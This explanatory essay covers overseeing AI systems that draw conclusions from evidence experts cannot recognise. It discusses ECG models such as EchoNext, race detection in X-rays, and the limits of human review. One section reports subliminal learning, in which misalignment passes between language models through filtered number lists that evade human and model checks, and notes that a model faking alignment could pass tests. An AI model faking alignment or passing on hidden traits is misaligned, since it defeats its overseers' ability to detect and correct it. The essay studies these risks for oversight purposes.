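# Overseeing AI That Reasons from Evidence Humans Do Not Recognize as Meaningful

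## What does it mean for evidence to go unrecognized?

Some AI systems reach accurate conclusions from information that human experts in the field cannot see, cannot name or would not count as a reason. This is a problem for overseers, the people or bodies responsible for accepting, rejecting or correcting a system's conclusions. Overseers normally judge a conclusion by checking whether the reasons for it hold up. With these systems, they can have a conclusion and a good record of past accuracy but no reasons to check.

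Medicine has a clear example in atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke and often comes and goes. Cardiologists diagnose it from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, but the tracing has to be recorded during an episode. *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Electrocardiograms Recorded in Sinus Rhythm* (Mrak, Naji and Dinevski, 2026) notes that ordinary screening often misses the intermittent form until complications appear. Between episodes, a cardiologist may correctly read a patient's tracing as normal, while a machine-learning model uses the same tracing to classify the patient as someone who has atrial fibrillation at other times. The review *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation* describes a study of 180,922 patients that tested a model on this task using only normal-rhythm tracings. The model flagged 79% of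 the patients who had the condition and cleared 79.5% of those who did not.

Suppose the hospital asks the cardiologist to approve one of those flags. She has the complete tracing and can read it as well as any of her colleagues, but she cannot point to anything in it that supports the diagnosis. She cannot tell whether the model responded to a slight abnormality in the heart or to a quirk of the recording equipment. If a second doctor challenged the result, she could defend it only by saying that the model's flags are usually worth taking seriously.

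### Evidence that nobody has noticed

Calling something evidence when no expert would accept it as evidence may sound like a misuse of the word. On the definition common in statistics and in much of philosophy, it is perfectly good usage. Information E is evidence about a conclusion H if H is more probable, or less probable, given E than without it:

P(H | E) ≠ P(H)

In the heart study's test group, 8.4% of patients already had a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation. Out of 1,000 such patients, 84 have the condition and 916 do not. The model correctly flags about 66 of the 84 and mistakenly flags about 188 of the 916. A flagged patient therefore has a 66 in 254 chance of having the condition, or 26%, and a patient whom the model clears has a chance of about 2.4%. The model used only the tracing, so the tracing must contain something that raises or lowers the probability from 8.4%.

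A flag is far from a diagnosis. About three in four flags go to patients with no diagnosis on record, though some of those patients may have had the condition undetected. The same review reports a nonrandomised trial of 1,003 people with a risk factor for stroke and no earlier diagnosis. Model-guided screening found atrial fibrillation in 10.6% of the high-risk group and 2.4% of the low-risk group, so the model can also sort people by risk before their condition is known.

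The inequality does not refer to an observer. Tracings of this kind contained the information for decades before anyone trained a model on them. This argument assumes that P is a frequency, in this case how often patients with tracings like this one turn out to have the disease. If P were one cardiologist's degree of belief, the tracing would not be evidence for her, because it leaves her belief unchanged. When P is a frequency, whether E is evidence is a matter of fact, and a whole profession can be wrong about it. The answer also depends on the population, since a pattern that goes with disease among one hospital's patients may not do so among another's.

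Unrecognized evidence is information that bears on a conclusion but that the relevant human experts cannot perceive, cannot name, or do not treat as bearing on it.

### Three ways to miss it

Sometimes evidence goes unrecognized because people cannot perceive it. A dog goes to the door a minute before anyone in the house hears the car. The sound of the engine is good evidence that someone is coming home, but it is still too faint for human ears. The family soon learns to put the kettle on when the dog moves, using the dog's reaction to a sound they cannot yet hear.

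In other cases, people can see the signal but don't connect it to the conclusion. A family may notice that someone's handwriting has become smaller over a year or two and think nothing of it, while a neurologist would think of Parkinson's disease. Whole professions can miss connections in the same way. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) describes intensive care for premature babies, where monitors continuously track heartbeat, blood oxygen, temperature and other measures. Hospitals normally recorded these readings at intervals or used them to set off alarms, and discarded almost everything else. When researchers ran a large-scale analysis of the data under medical supervision, they found patterns that preceded potentially fatal conditions and appeared before any symptoms.

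Teaching, like habit, can keep people from seeing a connection. The review *An Artificial Intelligence Analysis of Electrocardiograms* gives the standard view that classical ECG reading cannot recognize aortic stenosis, the narrowing of a heart valve. The cardiologist Pierre Elias and his team built EchoNext, a model that flags this and other structural heart disease from an ordinary ECG. Elias remembers learning in medical school that nobody could do this, according to Columbia DBMI's *AI Tool Designed To Catch Hidden Heart Disease Receives FDA Approval*.

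Evidence can also go unrecognized because people have no concept for it. Suppose a beginner at chess looks at a position where a knight cannot move without exposing its own king. She sees every piece and knows that their arrangement decides the game, but she does not recognize a pin because she has never learned the concept. A teacher can explain it in a minute, but there may be no one who can explain what a machine-learning model has detected. In their law review article *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) note that a model trained on images can construct features that have no equivalent in human thought and so cannot be described. They regard this as less of a worry in fields such as credit, where experts usually choose the inputs by hand, such as length of employment. It is more of a worry with raw signals like an ECG.

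These cases have no sharp boundaries between them, and nobody can be sure which one the heart tracing belongs to. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Electrocardiography* attributes the model's success to slight variations, too fine for the eye to see, in how the signal travels through the upper chambers of the heart. That may well be right, but the accuracy figures would look the same if the model had combined a dozen visible features in a way that no cardiologist has thought of, and those figures are most of the available evidence.

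### Opacity, inscrutability and nonintuitiveness

Writers on AI have given more attention to a related problem, which is that people cannot follow what happens inside the system. They usually start from a definition that the philosopher Paul Humphreys developed with computer simulations in mind. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all its "epistemically relevant elements", meaning those that matter to whether its result is justified. Opacity in this sense depends on the person as well as the process. A bank's scoring system can be opaque to an applicant even though the bank could explain it, which Müller calls shallow opacity. A process can also stop being opaque to someone, as when a student works through a proof. Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque if humans,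 by their nature, could never know all its relevant elements. He thought most processes in computational science were like this because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce.

Opacity alone need not be alarming. Humphreys points out that philosophers have long argued over whether the user of a scientific instrument must know what happens between input and output, and that large research teams produce results no single member fully understands. He insists that the opacity of computation has a different source. It would understandably trouble people more, because each part of a research team's work has at least one person who understands it.

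Later work has adjusted the definition. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, whom Müller quotes, ask whether the person can survey all the steps of the justification. The philosopher Claus Beisbart treats opacity as the degree to which it is hard for humans to know and understand why a method's outcomes arise. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, requires that the person responsible for the decision be able to survey the steps in time. This is a sensible addition for oversight, since an explanation is of little use to an overseer if it arrives too late to affect a patient's care.

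People who can see the steps in a model's reasoning may still not be able to make sense of them. Selbst and Barocas separate the problem of following a model's rules from the problem of making sense of them. They call a model inscrutable when its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that a person cannot grasp them. Grasping a model, in their view, requires at least being able to run it in one's head and predict how the output will change when an input changes. People can do this when there are few variables and the relationships are steady, but they lose track as variables are added, or when the output jumps or reverses direction while an input steadily rises.

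A model is nonintuitive when people can state its rules but cannot sensibly explain why those rules would hold. Selbst and Barocas use an example from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people by the fruit they eat at breakfast. People have no relevant intuition about a nonintuitive finding, whereas a counterintuitive finding contradicts what they expect, and an unintuitive one, like the shrinking handwriting, surprises them until somebody explains it.

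An invented example shows how far apart the two properties can be. Suppose a hospital predicts which patients will be back within a month by this rule:

- Add 2 points if the patient ordered soup on the first evening.
- Add 1 point if the patient signed the admission form in block capitals.

Suppose also that 30% of patients with 3 points come back, compared with 10% of patients overall, and that this holds up year after year. The score is easy to work out and the whole calculation is on the page, so it is hard to find any opacity in Humphreys's sense. There might be some in Durán and Formanek's sense, because the justification seems to need a step linking soup to relapse, and nobody can supply one. By the probabilistic definition, soup and block capitals together are evidence, but no doctor would recognize them as such. A doctor could make up a story, perhaps that people order soup when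 they feel too ill to chew, but Selbst and Barocas caution that the familiar causal stories people want from a model may be false.

Suppose another model predicts the same thing from 200 factors that a doctor would accept, such as age, kidney function and number of earlier admissions, and each factor moves the prediction in the direction textbooks would suggest. If the weight of each factor depends on the others, there are 19,900 pairs and 1,313,400 groups of three to consider, which is more than anyone can follow. The model is inscrutable, although the profession recognizes each piece of evidence it uses. Selbst and Barocas would not call it intuitive, because they hold that nothing can be intuitive about a model that cannot be interrogated at all. That seems right of the model as a whole, but a doctor can still reason about the individual factors. She knows that a kidney reading can mislead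 if the patient was badly dehydrated that day, and can discount the prediction accordingly. With the two-line rule, she can confirm that the patient ordered soup, but she doesn't know whether the order still matters if the kitchen had run out of everything else.

The heart model has both problems. Selbst and Barocas complained in 2018 that the law and the technical work on explaining models had focused almost entirely on inscrutability. Even if the doctor could see exactly how the model used the soup, she might still not understand why the soup was relevant.

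### What a reviewer ordinarily does

In an ordinary review, a senior cardiologist has to sign off a junior doctor's diagnosis of atrial fibrillation. She looks at the patient's heart tracing and checks whether it supports the diagnosis. The gaps between beats are irregular and the small wave that should come before each beat is missing, which matches the textbook criteria. If she has doubts, she asks the junior doctor why he ruled out another rhythm that looks similar. Then she writes down the finding and the grounds for it, so that the next doctor can disagree with her.

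Much of this relies on shared professional discourse, meaning the observations, concepts and standards of argument that members of a profession use to give and criticize reasons. Some of it doesn't, such as when a clerk checks that the tracing has the right patient's name on it or a technician checks that no electrode had come loose. But seeing a missing wave in a wobbly line takes the profession's training, and testing the step from the missing wave to the diagnosis takes its standards for when a sign is sufficient. Asking for reasons depends on the discourse most, because the answer has to be in terms that both doctors understand and about something that both accept as relevant. The senior doctor could do nothing with the answer "Because of the soup." A hospital can log a model's output, the date and the software version whatever the model relied on, but other people can criticize the grounds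 for the output only if they can weigh them.

Law depends on the same habits even more openly. Selbst and Barocas describe explanation as the lawyer's main craft, practiced when judges write opinions and administrators answer comments. They say explanations distinguish authority based on lawful process from that of an unaccountable person.

Doctors also use reasons to combine one finding with others. An ECG is only one element in a diagnosis, and the review *Artificial Intelligence and ECG* holds that clinicians need to understand how a model reached its decision in order to combine it with their overall assessment of the patient. In the heart study, for example, a flag multiplies the odds of atrial fibrillation by about 3.9 (79% divided by 20.5%, the share of healthy patients whom the model wrongly flags). Old age also raises the odds. A doctor may multiply the two factors together only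 if the flag and old age are independent among patients with the disease and among patients without it. If the model has in effect been detecting signs of age in the tracing, she would be counting age twice, and she cannot find this out by looking at the tracing.

People who cannot review a conclusion themselves commonly accept someone else's word for it, which philosophers call testimony. Accepting testimony is the everyday form of epistemic dependence, which means relying on others for a belief when one lacks the supporting evidence or could not assess it. The patient depends on the cardiologist in this way, and the cardiologist depends on the engineers who built the ECG machine. Whether a model's output can count as testimony is disputed.

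The other option is validation, which means testing a system's conclusions against known outcomes, regardless of how it reached them. The 79% figure for the heart model comes from validation, and the soup rule would pass too. Validation is called external when the data come from a place or population that played no part in building the system. For example, *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* tests a version of EchoNext, a model developed in New York hospitals, on MIMIC-IV, a separate database of patient records. Such a test requires an independent way to find out who is ill, in this case ultrasound images of the heart, but nobody needs a view on what the model used in the tracing.

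## What unrecognized signals have AI systems been found to use?

### Heart disease in an ordinary ECG

EchoNext, an ECG model from Pierre Elias's team, detects structural heart disease, which means faults in the heart's valves, walls or chambers. Doctors normally diagnose these faults with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart that costs more than an ECG and takes more expertise. The model is meant to identify the patients who should have the scan.

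The team paired ECGs with echocardiograms from the same patients. AJMC's *AI-Enhanced ECG Expands Access, Reduces Costs for Patients* (2025) reports 1,245,273 pairs from 230,318 adults. The team trained the model on 796,816 pairs and set aside about 80,000 patients for tuning and testing. The echocardiograms determined the correct answer for each ECG. In a public sample of the data, described in Elias and Finer's *EchoNext* (2026), an ECG counted as positive if an echocardiogram within the following year showed at least one listed abnormality, such as a heart wall at least 1.3 cm thick. Nobody had to mark anything on the ECGs, so the model could learn any pattern that correlated with the echocardiogram results, whether or not a cardiologist would have noticed it.

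The model also receives seven ordinary values, which NewYork-Presbyterian lists as age, sex, two heart rates and three time intervals from the tracing. Doctors know that heart disease becomes more common with age, so some of the model's success may come from evidence they already recognize.

Researchers often summarize the accuracy of such models with the AUROC, the probability that a system scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. EchoNext reached 0.852 on patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data, according to *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*. It did best on weakness of the right pumping chamber (0.91) and worst on wall thickness (0.77).

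Elias's team also compared the model with 13 cardiologists. The cardiologists read 150 tracings, some with the model's output and some without, and produced 3,200 readings. (Columbia DBMI gives the figure as 3,200 ECGs, but it counts readings.) They were right 64% of the time on their own and 69% with the model's help, while the model alone was right 77% of the time. AJMC's breakdown shows that the 77% is overall accuracy, since the model caught 72.6% of the patients with disease and cleared 80.7% of those without. Some accounts incorrectly describe it as the share of heart problems that the model found.

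Those figures are consistent only if about 42% of the tracings came from patients with disease, since 0.42 × 72.6 + 0.58 × 80.7 is about 77.3. Someone who answered "no disease" every time would therefore have scored about 58%. The model scored nineteen points above that and the cardiologists six, so the cardiologists did recognize something in the tracings, despite what Elias learned in medical school.

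Pérez and Bordallo point out in *AI can detect heart conditions from electrocardiograms with greater accuracy than cardiologists* that the cardiologists had no medical history or physical examination to go on. In a clinic, they could have asked about breathlessness and listened for a murmur. The study therefore compares only how well the model and the cardiologists read ECGs, and a cardiologist who could examine the patient might do much better than 64%. The cardiologists also lacked the model's training. Someone who studied one ECG and its scan result every minute, eight hours a day, would need about four and a half years to get through the training set. Perhaps people could learn to see some of what the model detects with enough practice.

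The team then ran EchoNext for eight months on nearly 85,000 patients who were having ECGs and had never had an echocardiogram. They did not share the model's flags with the patients' doctors, so the flags could not affect who got a scan. The model flagged 9%, or more than 7,500 people. Over the following year, 55% of those people had a first echocardiogram as part of their ordinary care, and nearly three quarters of those scanned had structural heart disease, twice the usual rate for first scans. The flag therefore carried information beyond a doctor's decision to order a scan.

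NewYork-Presbyterian estimates that scanning the other flagged patients might have found about 2,000 more cases if disease was equally common among them. It may have been less common, because doctors presumably ordered scans for the patients who seemed most ill. The number of cases the model missed during the run is also unknown, because nobody knows which of the unscanned patients had the disease.

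In a later trial in emergency departments, doctors did see the model's output. NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection* describes a 45-year-old man who arrived short of breath after exposure to wildfire smoke. His chest X-ray was normal, and doctors treated him for asthma and sent him home when he improved. EchoNext flagged his ECG, a follow-up scan showed advanced disease of the heart muscle, and he had a heart transplant six months after the diagnosis. One case is weak evidence about the model's error rate, but these doctors missed the disease even though they had the history and examination that the 13 cardiologists lacked.

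The US Food and Drug Administration cleared EchoNext on June 8, 2026. The clearance documents (FDA, 2026) report a test on 102,219 patients in four health systems in the United States and Canada, in which cardiologists interpreted the scans without knowing the ECG findings. The model flagged 73.7% of the patients with structural heart disease, but only 54.9% of those with aortic stenosis. It correctly gave negative results to 75.2% of the patients without structural heart disease. About 15% of the patients with negative results had the disease, which helps explain why the approved use excludes ruling it out. Doctors also may not rely on the model to make or confirm a diagnosis. The documents mention "subtle electrical patterns" as the evidence behind the flags but do not identify any of them.

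### Race in an X-ray

Radiologists generally believe that they can rarely tell a patient's race from a medical image and that race does not affect their work. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, had reason to doubt the second belief. Earlier research had found that models reading chest X-rays wrongly identified Black and female patients as healthy more often than white and male patients, even when given only the X-ray. One possible explanation was that the models could recognize race.

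Gichoya and colleagues trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. The researchers treat race as a social, political and legal category, not a biological one. The images included CT scans, mammograms, X-rays of the neck and hand, and chest X-rays from three large collections. In external validation, the AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms.

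An obvious thought is that the models were picking up something familiar that differs between groups on average, such as body weight or the frequency of certain diseases. The researchers tried predicting race from each of these without the image:

| Information used | AUROC without the image | AUROC with the image |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 | 0.91–0.99 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 | 0.91–0.99 |
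| Breast density and age | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | 0.64–0.65 | above 0.95 |

Gichoya and colleagues also looked for the signal in particular parts of the data. Black patients have denser bones on average, but the models still identified them with an AUROC of about 0.95 after the researchers removed the bone density information. Performance remained high among patients of similar body-mass index, among patients with no disease on the X-ray, and when all the images came from one hospital or one type of machine. The researchers concede that a combination of these and other features could account for part of the result, but they could not identify any specific feature that explained it.

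An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues conflicts with this finding, with an AUROC of only 0.66 on 1,296 chest X-rays from a single institution. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that the training method explains the low score, since most of the model was trained on other collections and only its last layers on the hospital's own images. They could not check this because they had no access to the data.

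The signal was also hard to destroy. Models could predict race both from low-pass filtered images, which keep only blurred shapes, and from high-pass filtered images, which keep only edges and texture. With high-pass filtering, they could still do so when a person could no longer make out any anatomy. Adding noise lowered the AUROC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. Cutting the image down to one ninth of its area usually made almost no difference. Even when the researchers shrank the X-ray to 4 × 4 pixels, the models did better than chance.

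There is less evidence about people than about models. None of the study's three groups of experiments tested radiologists, as Elias's team tested cardiologists, so the contrast between radiologists and models rests on the profession's beliefs about its own abilities. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) write that expert radiologists appear unable to recognize race from the images, "or at least not trained for" it. They also report that the features responsible were still unknown. Their own work examines whether a model that could recognize race uses that information.

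### Information a model contains and information it uses

The models in these studies are deep neural networks, in which a long series of layers turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and a final layer makes a prediction from a weighted sum of them. Gichoya and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease, kept the earlier layers fixed, and trained a new final layer to predict race from the same features. The new layer succeeded even where race and disease had little to do with each other. The researchers concluded that disease models are at risk of using race in their diagnoses.

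Glocker and colleagues object that this test cannot establish use. The features may contain information about race that the original final layer ignores. An invented example with four patients and two features shows how:

| Patient | Group | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 1 + feature 2 | Feature 1 − feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | X | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Bea | Y | 2 | 3 | 5 | −1 |
| Cy | X | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
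| Dov | Y | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

Suppose the disease model adds the two features and reports disease when the total is above 4. It reports disease in Ann and Bea, one from each group. A new final layer that subtracts the features will sort the patients perfectly into X and Y. The features already contained the group information, but it didn't affect the diagnosis, because each total belongs to one patient from each group.

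Glocker and colleagues regard models like this one as potentially safe. They worry about models whose two predictions are correlated, so that solving one task partly solves the other. Real data somewhat favor such models. In one of the X-ray collections that both teams used, 27% of scans from white patients showed fluid around the lungs, compared with 16% of scans from Black patients. A model that recognized race could gain a little accuracy on those data by lowering its estimated probability of fluid for every Black patient.

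Glocker and colleagues drew new test sets from the same X-rays, balanced for race, age and how common the disease was. This removed some, but not all, of the difference in error rates between racial groups, so part of the difference had come from the make-up of the original test data. They recommend combining balanced test sets with training on several tasks at once and direct inspection of the features, since retraining the final layer is not enough by itself. A radiologist who knows only that a model's features contain race still doesn't know whether race affected a particular diagnosis.

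### A preference for owls in lists of numbers

Language models can also pass signals to one another through text that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) start with two copies of the same language model. They instruct one copy, the teacher, to love owls and have it write lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers in a strict format. Then they train the other copy, the student, further on the remaining lists and ask it questions such as what its favorite animal is.

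*Nature* published the work in April 2026. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that in the GPT-4.1 experiment, the student named the teacher's favorite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favorite. This control was needed because training on number lists might itself have changed which animals a model names.

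By the probabilistic definition, the lists are therefore evidence about the teacher. Suppose someone finds a set of number lists and does not know whether the owl-loving teacher or an ordinary copy wrote them. Reading the lists would not help her find out, but she could train a fresh copy on them and ask for its favorite animal. If it answered "owl", the odds that the owl-loving teacher wrote the lists would rise about fivefold (60% divided by 12%).

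The method also transmitted more worrying traits. Cloud and colleagues used a misaligned teacher, one whose training had made it prone to harmful answers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists, but the student still became misaligned. Students also became misaligned when the teacher wrote out its reasoning on problems and the researchers kept only correct answers with harmless-looking reasoning. Students of well-behaved teachers did not become misaligned.

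The researchers checked whether the filters had missed any hints of the traits. They looked through many examples by hand and found none. Language models asked to classify the data did not reliably detect the traits, and neither did a model that was shown the examples in its prompt without being trained on them.

The best evidence against hidden hints is that the effect depends on a shared starting model. Lists from a teacher built on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student built on GPT-4.1 nano, but not one built on Qwen2.5, a model from another company. If the lists had contained a coded reference to owls, other capable models would probably have picked it up too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version.

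Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps explain this. A simplified version runs as follows. Let the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change d. For any given input, let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs change as the weights change. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

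s = η JᵀJd

where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between the student's move and the teacher's earlier change is

d · s = η |Jd|² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input was about. Filtering by meaning therefore fails. Deleting every 666 removes some inputs, but each remaining input still moves the student toward the teacher or leaves it where it was. The argument does not hold if the two models start from different weights, because their outputs then no longer differ by Jd.

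The theorem covers only a single tiny training step and does not predict how much of a trait will transfer. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, whereas the owl-loving teacher was only given different instructions. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a much simpler system, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. A student learned to recognize digits from the teacher's outputs even though its training included no pictures of digits and none of the teacher's scores for digits.

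Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Nature*'s announcement notes that the mechanism is still unclear and that favorite animals are very simple traits. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones. If the effect depends on LoRA, it may matter less for companies that retrain all the weights. But OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the paper concentrates on models with public weights and leaves the GPT-4.1 results largely unexplained.

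### Why people missed these signals

People can read every digit in the number lists, but they lack a concept for the pattern. The researchers looked for a connection with owls and found none. There may be no useful concept to find, since the pattern's effect depends on the weights of one family of models.

X-rays seem to contain more than one kind of racial signal. Models could identify race from filtered images in which people see no anatomy, and people apparently cannot perceive that signal. Models could also use images of only 4 × 4 pixels. A radiologist could measure all sixteen shades of gray in such an image, and so have the same information as the model, but still not know how those shades relate to race.

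EchoNext is harder to classify. The cardiologists' 64% accuracy shows that they recognize some of the evidence in a tracing. The FDA documents mention subtle patterns, which suggests that cardiologists cannot perceive the rest. As with the atrial fibrillation model, though, accuracy figures are not enough to classify EchoNext.

EchoNext has the clearest check against an independent outcome, because an ultrasound scan shows the heart itself. Gichoya and colleagues could compare their models' predictions with patients' self-reported race, which did not come from the images. No such record shows whether a disease model used race in a particular diagnosis. Cloud and colleagues knew the right answer in advance because they had chosen the teacher's traits. A company that trains its models on another model's output may not know that model's traits, and Cloud and colleagues warn that a model that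 only pretends to be aligned might show no problems when the company tests it.

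## What can a human reviewer still check?

A cardiologist who receives a flag from EchoNext cannot judge the evidence behind it, but she can do some of a reviewer's other work without knowing what the model detected.

### Checks that don't need the model's reasons

A reviewer can still rule out simple faults in the tracing, such as a wrong name or a loose electrode, and these faults matter. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) quotes a critic's example of a model that beat specialists at detecting diabetic eye disease during training but could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting there was poor. Anyone could have noticed the lighting, but an input can also look fine to people and be wrong for the model. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader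 in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which an X-ray manufacturer's software upgrade changed an AI tool's performance. A radiologist might see nothing odd in the new images.

The cardiologist can also ask whether the developers tested the model on patients like this one. Blackman and Veerapen point out that a clinician can compare a patient's age or ethnicity with the data behind a model, just as she would with the participants in a drug trial. The review *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools for the Screening of Structural and Valvular Heart* reports that rECHOmmend, another model that predicts structural heart disease from ECGs, was less accurate in patients with pacemakers or existing heart failure. A doctor who knows this can give less weight to a flag on a patient with a pacemaker, but she can make such adjustments only for differences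 that somebody has already tested.

A doctor can check whether the model's flag conflicts with other findings. If the patient had a normal heart scan last month, the flag is more likely to be mistaken. The conflict alone does not show whether the model or the scan was wrong, but the doctor can order another scan, which she knows how to interpret.

She can weigh the cost of an error, too. Suppose a model screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill, and flags 75 of the ill and 180 of the healthy. Let B be the benefit of scanning a patient who is ill and C the cost of scanning one who is healthy. Scanning everyone with a flag does more good than harm if

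75B > 180C

or in other words if B is more than 2.4 times C. Finding heart disease early is probably worth far more than 2.4 unnecessary ultrasounds. If a flag led straight to surgery, the answer could be different.

### Checks that fail

A senior doctor may learn from a later scan that a model's flag was wrong, but she still won't know what caused the error or which other patients it affects. When a junior doctor misdiagnoses a patient, she can often find the step where he made the mistake, such as reading electrical noise as an irregular heartbeat. She can then correct him and check his other patients for the same mistake.

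The cardiologist also cannot judge whether a patient is an exception. Endurance training can enlarge a healthy heart and change its ECG. If a colleague suspected disease in a marathon runner because of an unusually tall wave, she would discount that sign. If a model flags the runner, she doesn't know whether to discount the flag, because the model may have responded to the effects of training or to something else. Figures on the model's accuracy among runners would help, but the next patient may be unusual in a way for which no such figures exist.

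*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes radiologists who ran into this problem at Urbanside, the paper's name for a large American teaching hospital. One AI tool there estimated the maturity of children's bones from an X-ray of the hand. A radiologist said that her department might disagree with the tool if it was relying on the wrist bones, which some radiologists there considered less dependable. A colleague asked whether it was, and neither of them knew.

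### Rejecting flags without a visible sign

A reviewer who cannot assess the model's evidence may rely instead on evidence she can assess. She might, for instance, reject every one of the 255 flags in the example where she sees no sign of disease herself.

| Group | Ill | Healthy | Share who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| All flags | 75 | 180 | 29% |
| Flags she accepts | 25 | 18 | 58% |
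| Flags she rejects | 50 | 162 | 24% |

Her veto has improved precision and accuracy, but it has also lost 50 of the 75 ill patients whom the model found. Precision, the share of flagged patients who are ill, has doubled from 29% to 58%, and false alarms have dropped from 180 to 18. Overall accuracy has risen from 79.5% to 90.7%, although rejecting every flag would have given 90%. The flagged patients she rejected have a 24% chance of being ill, more than twice the base rate of 10%.

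The missing sign lowers a flagged patient's chance of being ill from 29% to 24%. Her mistake is to treat this small drop as conclusive.

The hospital could have reduced false alarms without her by raising the score at which the model flags a patient. If the scores of ill and healthy patients follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold high enough to leave 18 false alarms would still catch about 30 ill patients, five more than she did. Her veto also raises the threshold for action, by requiring a visible sign as well as a flag. She would overrule a flag on a patient with no visible sign whether the model's evidence was excellent or worthless, so her veto does not test that evidence.

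A higher threshold is sometimes right. Rejecting those 212 flags makes sense if missing an ill patient is less than 3.24 times as bad as a false alarm (162 false alarms divided by 50 ill patients). A doctor could perhaps defend that ratio if the next step were a dangerous operation, but hardly if it were an ultrasound.

Warren and colleagues found a similar pattern in breast screening. In England's screening program, two people read each mammogram, and a further review called arbitration settles disagreements about whether to recall the woman for more tests. Some centers arbitrate every recall. The researchers took old mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centers and replaced the second reader with an AI tool from Google. Twenty-two readers then arbitrated in pairs. The records covered more than three years after each mammogram, so the researchers knew which women were later found to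 have cancer.

Before arbitration, the first reader and the tool together had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers (cancers that cause symptoms between screenings), while two human readers had flagged 15.4%. Arbitration reduced these figures to 8.8% and 5.9%, removing most of the tool's advantage, but it also raised the share of healthy women whom the AI-assisted process correctly cleared from 88.2% to 96.8%.

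The pairs overruled the tool on 2,307 women without cancer and 93 women with it. So 3.9% of the women in these cases had cancer, compared with 1.6% of all the women in the study. As in the invented example, this group was more than twice as likely to be ill as the average.

However, these readers had better grounds than the reviewer in the example. Three quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, which the readers could compare with the new ones but the tool does not analyze. The readers could also inspect the areas the tool had marked. Researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the women, and in 36 of those the tool had not marked it, so a reader who saw healthy tissue in a marked area may have been right. Some of the cancers may also have been too small at the time for further tests to confirm. Warren and colleagues suggest that readers may have overruled the tool because they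 could not see why it recommended a recall, but their study cannot separate that explanation from the others.

### Defer or override

To do better than the model, a reviewer has to override it mainly when it is wrong, and she often has no way to tell when that is. Always deferring to the model adds nothing to its accuracy. But if she overrides it whenever familiar evidence is missing, she can discard the cases the hospital bought it to find.

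Researchers call success at this task complementarity. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it as

L(team) < min{L(human), L(AI)}

where L measures how far a set of conclusions is from the truth, for example by the share that are wrong. The cardiologists in the EchoNext study did not achieve it. On the figures from NewYork-Presbyterian, even with the model's output in front of them they were right eight points less often than the model alone. They took some of its advice, but they would have done better on those tracings by taking all of it.

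Ferrario and colleagues stress that nobody can calculate complementarity without the correct answers, so a reviewer cannot use it to decide whom to believe about the patient in front of her. In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, when consultants disagreed with an AI tool about a mammogram, the tool was right 55% of the time. It was right in 63% of disagreements with senior residents and 67% with junior ones. A consultant who always deferred to the tool would therefore replace a correct answer with a wrong one in 45% of her disagreements with it.

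One way around the dilemma is to stop asking people to second-guess the model. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) reports that Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar argue for clearly separate roles for AI and radiologists. EchoNext's approved use already resembles this, since the cardiologist diagnoses from the ultrasound, where she can recognize the evidence. A doctor still has to decide whether to order a scan when the model flags a patient, but she can base much of that decision on costs and error rates.

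### Information the model lacks

Human reviewers can improve on a model when they know something the model was never given. Suppose some of the 255 flagged patients had a heart scan six months ago. Suppose also that these scans look normal in 95% of people who are now healthy and 10% of people who are now ill, either because the scan missed the disease or because the disease developed later. If all 255 had been scanned, we would expect normal scans in 171 of the 180 healthy patients and 7.5 of the 75 ill ones. A flagged patient with a normal scan therefore has about a 4% chance of being ill, well below the 10% base rate.

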